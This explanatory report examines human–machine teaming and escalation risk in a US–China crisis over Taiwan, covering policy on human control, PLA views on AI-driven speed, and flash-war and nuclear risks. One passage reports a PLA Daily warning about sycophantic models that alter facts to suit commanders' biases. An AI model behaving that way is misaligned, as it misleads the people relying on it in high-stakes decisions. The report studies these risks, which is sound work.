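# Human–machine teaming and the risk of escalation in a US–China crisis

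## What human–machine teaming means and what both governments promise about human control

Human–machine teaming is an arrangement in which AI systems and people share the work of sensing, deciding and acting. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can find and fire at an incoming missile by themselves. The US military and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, now want AI to help with judgment as well, by picking out targets, interpreting what an adversary is doing and suggesting responses to commanders. AI appeals to them largely because it is fast. The worry is that in a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, two forces that both react faster might slide into a war that neither government wanted. Both governments have promised to keep people in control, but how much those promises cover depends on which part of a military decision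 they apply to.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose a US destroyer is sailing east of Taiwan while the Chinese navy holds an exercise nearby. At two in the morning, an uncrewed American patrol boat thirty miles ahead of the destroyer goes silent. A Chinese frigate is close to its last known position. The destroyer's crew now work through a decision cycle, in which they observe events, interpret them, choose a response, carry it out, and start again with whatever has happened in the meantime.

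At the observing stage, software combines radar tracks, satellite pictures and intercepted radio signals, and within seconds puts the missing boat at the top of the watch officer's screen. The officer decides where to point the ship's other sensors and how much to trust them. To interpret the boat's silence, a model compares it with past encounters and estimates a 60 per cent chance that the frigate has jammed and seized the boat, and a 40 per cent chance that the cause is a collision or breakdown. An intelligence officer may know something that the model's data doesn't include, such as that the same boat lost its radio link twice last week.

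A planning tool then offers the captain a ranked list of responses: hail the frigate by radio, send a helicopter to look, jam the frigate's radar to protect the helicopter, or bring the destroyer within weapons range. The captain has to consider how the frigate's officers will see each one, and may want to ask headquarters, which takes time. Once the captain chooses, a pilot flies the helicopter, but software runs the jammer. The ship's defensive guns can fire on their own at anything that comes too close.

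If the captain sends the helicopter and orders the jamming, the Chinese crew on the frigate sees its screens fill with noise as an American aircraft approaches. That crew then begins its own decision cycle, with its own software. Each side reacts to what the other has just done, so neither captain alone controls the pace.

Military writers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". A person is in the loop if the system cannot act without their approval, as with the captain and the jammer. A person is on the loop if they can supervise the system and stop it, like an officer who watches the defensive guns with a hand near the override. A person is out of the loop if they have no part in the action. The silent patrol boat would be an example if its radio had failed and its instructions allowed it to shoot at boarders. The labels describe only authority, so an officer who has eight seconds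 to approve a recommendation and no means of checking it is still in the loop. The wider vocabulary is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon pushing AI into weapons without agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Escalation, a rise in the level of violence, also comes in several kinds, depending on what the person responsible intended. It is deliberate if the captain sinks the frigate to punish the seizure, knowing this to be a step up. It is accidental if nobody chose the act, as when the destroyer's guns fire on a Chinese rescue drone misidentified as a missile. It is inadvertent if someone chose the act but did not expect its effect, as when the American captain orders the jamming to protect a helicopter and the Chinese captain, suddenly blind, takes it for the start of an attack. No equipment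 failed in this last case and a person approved the jamming, so human approval is a better safeguard against accidents than against inadvertent escalation.

Whether the Chinese captain fires will depend partly on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first. If both captains think they may lose the chance to shoot by waiting, the crisis is unstable, even if neither wants to fight.

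### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers both semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can choose and attack targets without further human involvement once switched on. The directive is mainly a rule against accidents, in the sense used above. When it first appeared, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted its aim of making failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

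It has two central requirements, which the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian summarises in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

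The directive is less strict than readers often assume. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that does not appear in it. Some systems, including cyber weapons, were exempt from the review. An "appropriate" level of judgment has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On a broad reading, an officer who chooses the patrol area and the type of target has exercised judgment over a shot that the weapon takes by itself hours later.

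The 2023 reissue lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a working group and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions. These turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow, but Breaking Defense (2023), a trade news site, found no major new limits in the text. The Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that officials can waive the review and that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department has disclosed almost nothing about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders have little way to judge how strictly officials apply it.

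The directive has another gap that matters more in a crisis at sea. It governs weapon systems, so it is easier to apply to the jammer and the guns in the incident above than to the software that gave a 60 per cent chance of seizure or the tool that ranked the captain's options. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition.

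That proposal was prompted by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 and which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a new review every year. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum hints at the standard its drafters had in mind by calling for "controllable" AI systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which describes a person on the loop. Responsibility stays with commanders and heads of agencies, an arrangement that Nguyen and Horowitz contrast with oversight by outside regulators in *What Trump's National Security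 AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz oversaw the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon.

Congress has moved modestly in the opposite direction. In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put much of the existing policy, including the review, into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft is more specific than the directive, the Arms Control Association reported. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how each system selected its targets and a register of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft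 would also assign testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The American promise is stronger for nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, used the phrase that the directive avoids. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes "informing" the decision, it covers the warnings and assessments on which a president would rely, as well as the launch order. In October 2024 the same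 administration repeated the commitment in a list of forbidden uses of AI, part of the framework that accompanied its National Security Memorandum-25.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission does not by itself withdraw the 2022 commitment, which was made in a separate document, but it removes one of the government's written statements of it. The Senate committee's bill would put a narrower version of the commitment into law. It would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but does not address the information behind that decision. It also omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that another senator had proposed.

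### What China has said

China's public commitments are broad and include little procedural detail. Beijing has repeatedly argued that states, especially major powers, should develop military AI prudently, keep it safe, reliable and under human control, and prevent its misuse and uncontrolled spread, according to Qi's summary in Xiao and colleagues, which cites China's position paper on regulating military applications of AI among other documents. China also wants states to agree on rules at the United Nations. Qi thinks the Chinese approach is "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one. That is hard to accept if regulation means rules that bind a country's own officers. The position paper is a diplomatic text addressed to other governments, and the PLA seems not to have published any counterpart to Directive 3000.09, with its named officials and points of review.

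As of June 2024, the PLA had also not published official guidance on "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war organised around AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, adds that official definitions of the term remain purposefully vague, although Xi Jinping has urged the military towards it since 2017 and it appears in the country's five-year plan. Outsiders have to infer PLA thinking from journal articles, and many of the writers expect AI to shorten the decision cycle. An American officer who wondered whether the frigate's weapons could fire without a human order would therefore find principles but no published rule.

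### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, another of the contributors to Xiao and colleagues, calls this "a clear red line". It is also a bare principle. Sun himself proposes that the two sides break nuclear systems down into their separate steps and work out the risk at each, because he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. (Experts dispute how far AI should enter that system at all.)

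The official talks then lapsed for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, but the two sides were vague about what it would cover. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from that month, notes that the Chinese announcement didn't specify the scope. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a different problem from two navies misreading each other.

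After another summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Such a channel addresses the danger, described by Xiao Qian in the Tsinghua collection, that one government will mistake a malfunction in the other's systems for a deliberate attack. It would have helped with the silent patrol boat only if word could have reached the two captains before they made their next decisions.

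Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to Bessent, reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his description of it from a television interview the next day. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first promise covers every military decision but calls only for involvement, which a person on the loop might satisfy. The second rules out autonomy, but only for "major" actions. Later in the interview, Bessent gave a third version, that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

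China's account was more general, saying that AI should be kept "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). "Control" is a stronger word than "involved", but China's account left out Bessent's reference to major actions. Voice of America noted that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

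The most important gap is the meaning of "major". A missile strike on a port would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear whether jamming a frigate's radar, shooting down a drone or disabling a satellite link for ten minutes would. Bessent did not say who would decide, or whether the test is the size of the action or of its likely consequences. On the American reading, everything the American captain did in the invented incident could fall below the threshold, but the Chinese captain, with blank screens and a helicopter approaching, might well place it above.

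## The case that faster decisions prevent war, and the doubt that AI delivers them

Many advocates of faster military decisions believe that speed prevents wars. If a defender can spot an attack early and respond before it succeeds, an attacker has less to gain by starting one. American officials and arms companies make this case openly. Chinese military writers make it less often, because most of them focus on how to use AI to win a war and tend to assume that deterrence follows from being able to win. Sceptics question both groups' assumption that AI will help commanders decide faster as well as get information to them faster.

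### What PLA writers expect from speed

China's leaders have given the PLA a direction but few details. Their 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". In July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to a state news agency report cited in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). *The Science of Military Strategy*, a series of textbooks for PLA officers, carries more authority than a newspaper article but is still teaching material. The 2013 edition, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described using cyberattacks and similar means to paralyse an enemy's chain of command. The 2020 edition, from the National Defense University, added material on intelligentized warfare.

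Articles in PLA newspapers and journals provide more detail. Dahm (2020) explains in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that these articles have the military establishment's tacit endorsement, but that they are far from official guidance and their writers often disagree.

Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* collects several versions of a recurring idea, "human-machine collaborative decision making", mostly from 2019 and 2020. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* that battles will change faster than a human brain can follow, so a commander working alone will decide too late. Dong wanted software that constantly analyses the situation and prompts the commander to act. Li Minghai of the National Defense University proposed that machines do the calculating while people keep the high-level decisions that call for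 some artistry. A "cloud brain" would connect scattered units and rebuild the network after a cyberattack. Li also thought that AI might one day make strategic decisions without human involvement.

Yuan Yun and two co-authors at the Academy of Military Science were more specific about who should decide what. At the tactical level, which includes air defence, missile defence and defending networks, they would give AI authority to command, because people react too slowly. In campaign planning, AI could take over part of the work of choosing targets and allocating forces. At the strategic level, people would still decide when fighting starts and stops, and control any weapon that could kill on a large scale.

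Yuan's group also made an exception for politically sensitive situations, in which they wrote that people should command directly even in a tactical action. A standoff with an American destroyer off Taiwan would surely qualify. But the exception only helps if someone recognises the sensitivity and takes control back from the software before it fires, which is hardest in the fast engagements for which Yuan's group wanted AI.

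Iida found no consensus in the PLA on how to divide command between people and AI, and not even an agreed term for it. Still, the military's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, keeps insisting that commanders have the last word. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles for phrases to that effect and counted 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew almost as fast, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the rise partly reflects greater interest in the subject. Lim treats the count as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, which may differ from what its officers believe.

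The expectation that the faster side will win comes from an older PLA theory. Chinese strategists see a modern military as a system of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons. In Dahm's account, the PLA plans to crash the information networks that hold an enemy's system together, then destroy the disconnected pieces with long-range fire. Under this theory, the side that adapts its own system faster wins. Several Chinese authors identify decision-making as the bottleneck in the decision cycle, so they want AI there most. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, adds that PLA theorists expect the advantage to go to whichever side better combines human creativity with machine calculation.

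Deterrence appears in this literature mainly as part of the hope of winning with little effort. Dahm writes that if the PLA could paralyse an opponent, it might not need to destroy much of the opponent's force, and an opponent who expected paralysis might stay out of the war. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Engineering University, recently made a related argument in the journal *China Military Science*. According to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Zhu wants AI to automate decisions in real time and help the PLA outpace its adversary. Zhu also argues that building "unique" strategic deterrents would bring China large gains for a fairly small investment, and favours work on hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and uncrewed systems. China would use anti-ship missiles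 to keep American aircraft carriers away from Taiwan, so the argument fits a strategy of deterring American intervention.

Other Chinese writers start from the same premises but see a greater risk of war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, read 52 articles from Chinese official media and found that some writers expected AI to favour whoever moves first, even to the point of pre-emption. Some also thought war would become more likely, because robots reduce its casualties and expense and give weaker countries a better chance against stronger ones. A plan to blind the enemy at the start also works best for the side that attacks first. PLA writing is therefore good evidence that Chinese officers value speed, but weak evidence that speed would keep the peace.

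### The American case

The American argument for human–machine teaming has been about deterrence from the beginning. Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, made teaming the centre of the "Third Offset", a plan to restore a technological lead over China and Russia so that neither would think a conventional war worth trying. CSBA notes that Work's phrase for AI-driven combat, "algorithmic warfare", now appears in Chinese writing too.

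Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission argued that missile salvos, drone swarms and cyberattacks would soon come too fast for unaided people to stop. Adversaries would therefore be more tempted to attack a military without AI than one they knew could use AI to defeat such attacks.

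The commissioners thought this required precautions. They asked the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They wanted talks with both countries about AI's effect on crisis stability, common standards with allies for testing autonomous weapons, and research into how to verify future agreements. They also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", limits built into military systems to prevent them from escalating a conflict in agreed situations without a human decision. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody could yet verify compliance. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on the nuclear principle but have announced nothing like the tripwires.

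The Department of War (2026) was much less cautious in its current AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January from the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth. Its best-known phrase is "speed wins". Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its users want. The commission had wanted testing to be one of the safeguards, but Hegseth listed it, along with certification, among the possible "blockers" to remove. He also created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law.

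The memorandum's demands for speed are mostly about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him telling officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI. Faster adoption doesn't have to mean faster decisions in battle, since a navy could install a new model every month and still give its captains an hour to think.

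Two of the strategy's seven main projects do concern decisions in a crisis. Agent Network is to supply AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves, for everything from campaign planning to strikes. Project Grant is about deterrence, which Hegseth wants to move from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The wording is vague, but it seems to mean pressing an opponent continually and measuring the response. That might show American commanders what deters China, but it might also give the Chinese captain from the earlier incident more activity to interpret and no way to tell which of it is only pressure.

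Defence-technology executives have made the boldest claims. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argues with Nicholas Zamiska in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and an age of deterrence by AI is beginning. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, opened his 2025 talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan and argued that large numbers of autonomous weapons could prevent it. Both men would profit if governments agreed with them, and Palantir already supplies the command software on which the Pentagon is building Agent Network. They may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

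Evidence that AI helps deter war is hard to find, partly because nobody can observe a war that deterrence prevented. AI is also harder to display than other weapons. A government can parade a missile or sail a carrier through a strait, but it can't easily show a rival how good its targeting software is without helping the rival defeat it. Chinese leaders won't be deterred by American software if they underestimate it, and if they overestimate it, they may fear a disarming attack and feel pressure to act first.

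### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

Another argument for speed, separate from deterrence, is that it could give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a possible attack. Their staff must first work out whether the attack is real. If AI shortens that work, leaders have longer to think, consult and call the other side.

Suppose radar gives a government ten minutes' warning of incoming missiles, and analysts need six minutes to assess the signal. That leaves leaders four minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, they have nine, which might be enough to catch a false alarm.

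The ten minutes of warning depend partly on the rival, which can shorten them with faster weapons and faster planning, and has the same reasons to buy AI. The time left to decide is the warning time minus the assessment time, so leaders still gain time only if warning shrinks by less than assessment does, which is five minutes here.

| Invented case | Warning (minutes) | Assessment (minutes) | Left to decide (minutes) |
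|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| AI, rival no faster | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| AI, rival somewhat faster | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AI, rival much faster | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No AI, rival much faster | 2 | 6 | None |

The last two rows show why neither government is likely to forgo AI. Once its rival can force an answer within two minutes, a government with AI has one minute to decide, while a government without it has to decide before its analysts have finished. Each side is better off with AI whatever the other does, but both may end up with less than the four minutes they had to decide at the start.

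Leaders also have to want to spend the saved minutes thinking. The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (2026), a press release, to cut the time needed "to identify a critical development and act". By that description, much of the saved time will go into acting sooner. China also may not see better American sensing as harmless early warning. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reported that a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers worried that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles.

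The argument is strongest for a single ambiguous warning when the rival is not racing, such as a radar fault on a quiet night. It is much weaker during a crisis over Taiwan, when both forces are on alert.

### Prediction and judgment

Everything so far assumes that AI makes decisions faster. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, questioned this in their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*. They split a decision into parts, including prediction and judgment. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a frigate has seized a patrol boat. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They argued that AI makes prediction easier, and so makes good data and sound judgment more valuable.

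The destroyer captain's choice about jamming shows the difference. The software estimates a 60 per cent chance that the frigate seized the boat. Suppose the captain rates the harm of leaving the helicopter unprotected near a hostile frigate at 10, and the harm of jamming an innocent frigate also at 10. The expected harm is then 6 without jamming (0.6 × 10) and 4 with it (0.4 × 10), so the captain should jam. But if the captain thinks jamming an innocent ship could start a battle, and rates that harm at 30, the expected harm of jamming rises to 12 and the captain should hold off. The prediction is the same, but jamming now makes sense only if the estimated probability is above 75 per cent. The captain cannot determine from radar data whether 30 is the right number.

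Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that AI suits tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics, better than it suits command in war. Armed forces that adopt it will need extra people and procedures to manage data and settle priorities, and enemies will attack both. They therefore expected wars with AI to involve more confusion and organisational friction, rather than the quick robotic victories others foresaw.

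The Pentagon's description of Agent Network is consistent with their view. Officials say the agents will put options in front of commanders "within seconds" and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. That speed applies to producing the options, not to choosing among them. If commanders weigh the options properly, the whole decision will speed up by much less, and may even slow down if they have more options to consider. If they approve the top option at once, the decision will be fast, but the human judgment officials promise will be a formality. The release gives no measurements that would show which happens.

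China's military may be especially short of judgment. In January 2026 the defence ministry put two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, under investigation. In Lim's account they were the last men at the top of the PLA with much operational experience. Their removal left the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, with only Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of the army's competence. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, AI is a poor replacement for the generals because it supplies prediction rather than the judgment the PLA has lost.

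It is less certain how much Chinese command culture would slow decisions. Officers who fear punishment may refer a choice to their superiors even when software has given them an answer in seconds. CSBA reports that PLA theorists hope AI will improve the military's centralised decision-making, which implies that many choices will still go to the top. Dahm, however, thinks it is a mistake to see the PLA as rigid and Soviet-style, because Chinese planners try to build command into their plans and systems beforehand so that units can carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. That could make the PLA quick in a war that follows the plan, but it would be less useful in an incident nobody had planned for.

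### What Chinese experts think is missing

Chinese specialists also doubt whether the technology will work as promised. In the survey introduced earlier, Bresnick read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of those, and defence-industry engineers and civilian academics wrote most of the rest.

They worried a good deal about data. Some units still keep records on paper. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data on which to train a model, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, since participants often don't know what happened and the enemy is trying to mislead them. Several authors also doubted that the data would arrive in time, because drones lose their links when an enemy jams them and communication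 under water is very limited. One group wrote that sensors at sea struggle to tell military from civilian ships in crowded areas, which would include the waters around Taiwan.

Testing was another weak point. The authors thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and complained that the PLA lacked common testing standards. Without good tests, operators have little basis for trusting a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. An officer who distrusts a recommendation will check it, which uses up the time the software saved. In the missile-warning example, five minutes of checking would cancel the whole gain. Trusting the system too readily is quicker, but some authors warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment, and thought that relying too heavily on AI could lead to inadvertent escalation.

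The survey has limits as evidence. Bresnick points out that many of the authors may not know what the PLA has built, that those who do may not be free to write about it, and that censorship affects what Chinese journals print. Authors who want research money also have a motive to stress how far behind China is. But the authors were writing for Chinese colleagues and had little reason to reassure Americans.

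### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 change

The papers in Bresnick's survey are also old by the standards of AI. They describe AI as "weak", good for narrow tasks with clear boundaries and unable to reason beyond mathematical calculation. That is no longer true. Current models reason through open-ended problems and can explain a recommendation in ordinary language, and the Pentagon is building a network of agents to search intelligence systems continuously. According to InternetUA, the United States has also used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. These developments weaken the claim that AI is too limited to speed up military planning.

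Better reasoning does less to answer the objections about data. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of American operational data as an advantage that no other military can match. Much of that data comes from wars against insurgents, who had no navy and little ability to jam American radios. No one has data from a war between the United States and China. A model that reasons well will make better use of limited evidence, but it can't recover a signal that the enemy has jammed, and a clever enemy will feed it false ones. China also has a problem with its supply of chips. InternetUA reports that at least seven university laboratories supporting the PLA have been trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

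Better models have also changed the problem of trust without solving it. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported that *PLA Daily* called in June 2026 for action against the "severe threat" of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Older systems gave commanders answers they could not follow, whereas a sycophantic model gives them a clear and persuasive account of what they already believe. A captain who suspects that the frigate is hostile would get agreement within seconds and probably decide faster because of it.

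Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction also needs some adjustment. A modern model can generate an argument for treating one outcome as worse than another, which looks a lot like judgment. If a government has ranked its priorities in advance, a model can apply them quickly and consistently. But leaders often work out what they are willing to risk only as a crisis unfolds, and they may change their minds after a phone call. AI has removed much of the delay in collecting information and drawing up plans. Most of the remaining delay is the time people take to decide what they want, and in a confrontation over Taiwan they could use that time to decide to stop.

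## The case that faster decisions make a crisis harder to stop

Stopping a crisis takes time. Someone has to notice that it is escalating, find out what the other side is doing and persuade it to hold back too. Critics of faster military decisions think AI could reduce the time available for this in several ways, and in most of them a person would still give the orders.

### Flash war and the stock market

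A flash war is a conflict that automated systems escalate by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares it to the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. A trading program had begun selling a huge number of futures contracts, which are bets on where the market is heading. Other firms' high-speed programs responded to the falling price, and to each other, by selling as well, although none of the firms wanted a crash.

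Something similar could happen between two fleets. Suppose an American drone flies closer to a Chinese drone to identify it. The Chinese software classes the approach as a threat and jams the American drone. The American software classes the jamming as an attack and aims a missile at the ship controlling the Chinese drone. Each program has followed rules that looked sensible to the people who wrote them, but nobody has tested the two sets of rules together. Neither country will reveal enough about its systems for such a test, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), so the first test will probably be a real confrontation.

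A pause ended the 2010 crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, reported that its system automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. The month after the crash, regulators approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained that the new rules required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. But Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

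The pause worked because markets have features that two rival navies lack. Every trader in the contract used the same exchange, which could shut them all out at once, and regulators could impose the same rule on every exchange. Everyone could also use a single number, the price, to judge when trading had become too volatile. Exchanges can cancel a mistaken trade afterwards, whereas neither navy could undo the sinking of a ship.

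Each side could still build circuit breakers into its own forces, much like the tripwires that the National Security Commission on AI proposed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania considers the 2010 reforms a promising model for military AI. A fleet that pauses alone risks letting its opponent attack unopposed. This objection is serious once missiles are flying, but weaker in a standoff where nobody has fired, because the spiral depends on both sides reacting and one side may be able to stop it by not reacting. CME paused trading only on its own exchange, yet the pause helped share prices elsewhere recover.

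Distance also limits how fast a war can move. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and an exchange of salvos several hours, while an invasion would last days at least. He thinks it will take 30 or 40 years for large-scale fighting to become too fast for humans to control, except in cyberspace, where an attack can disable a network in seconds. It may happen sooner, now that the Pentagon is building Agent Network. For now, a flash war is most plausible where opposing machines are already close together, as drones, jammers and ships' defensive guns would be off Taiwan.

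### Pressure on the people in charge

Most of the other dangers involve people who make bad decisions because they are in a hurry. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank where Scharre works, names five pathways by which military AI could make war between the two countries more likely:

- many small improvements that together give China a military edge
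- effects on decision-making and information
- uncrewed autonomous systems
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- command, control and communications

Speed makes a crisis harder to stop mainly through its effects on decision-making and on command and communications. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) explained to a congressional commission how each might work.

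AI can leave leaders less time to make high-stakes decisions. According to AI Frontiers, leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first few days, and President Kennedy had time to drop them.

Attacks on communications create a different kind of pressure. Suppose an American commander in the Pacific sees the links to several missile batteries fail one after another, because AI has helped the PLA find weak points in the network. The commander can still reach the remaining batteries but may lose contact with them within ten minutes, so firing now looks safer than waiting. A Chinese commander would feel the same if American AI were attacking Chinese networks. Stokes calls these "use or lose" pressures. In this example a person, not the AI, gives the order to fire, but has no time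 to find out whether the links failed because of an attack or a fault.

The AI itself may also be at fault. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers what happens when leaders discover that someone has compromised one of their AI systems. They may no longer know which of their forces will work, and if war already looks likely, they may decide to strike while they can. The brief recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intentions.

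Chinese civilian scholars describe a similar danger. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University traces it from single engagements to nuclear strategy. In a single engagement, AI shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and the harm is usually contained, though it can spread. Across a theatre of war, AI connects many units and speeds them all up. Qi warns that such a battlefield could "exceed the control of human commanders", or "seduce" them into turning an isolated incident into a wider fight. AI would then be a "risk amplifier" as well as a way to make each weapon more effective.

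Qi also thinks the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Countries in an ordinary dilemma would be content to keep what they have. Qi believes both China and the United States want AI to shift the balance in their own favour, which would make reassurance harder.

Tsinghua's centre does research for Chinese ministries and published the collection in English, so the essay may be partly meant for foreign readers. But Bresnick found similar worries about inadvertent escalation in journals written for Chinese readers. It is less clear whether PLA commanders share these worries strongly enough to slow down.

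### Whether AI could threaten a nuclear deterrent

A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700, by AI Frontiers' count, so China has more reason to worry about losing some. It protects part of its force by moving missiles on trucks and putting others in submarines. AI could make them harder to hide by combining satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow each launcher as it moves. The United States might then destroy most of the launchers and rely on missile defences to stop the few missiles that survived.

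If Chinese leaders came to believe this, they would be under pressure to use their weapons before losing them. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and its leaders would have milder options, such as scattering the launchers or preparing to fire on warning of an attack. But American satellites would probably detect some of that activity, and American software might classify it as preparation for a strike, which would leave both governments less time to decide what to do.

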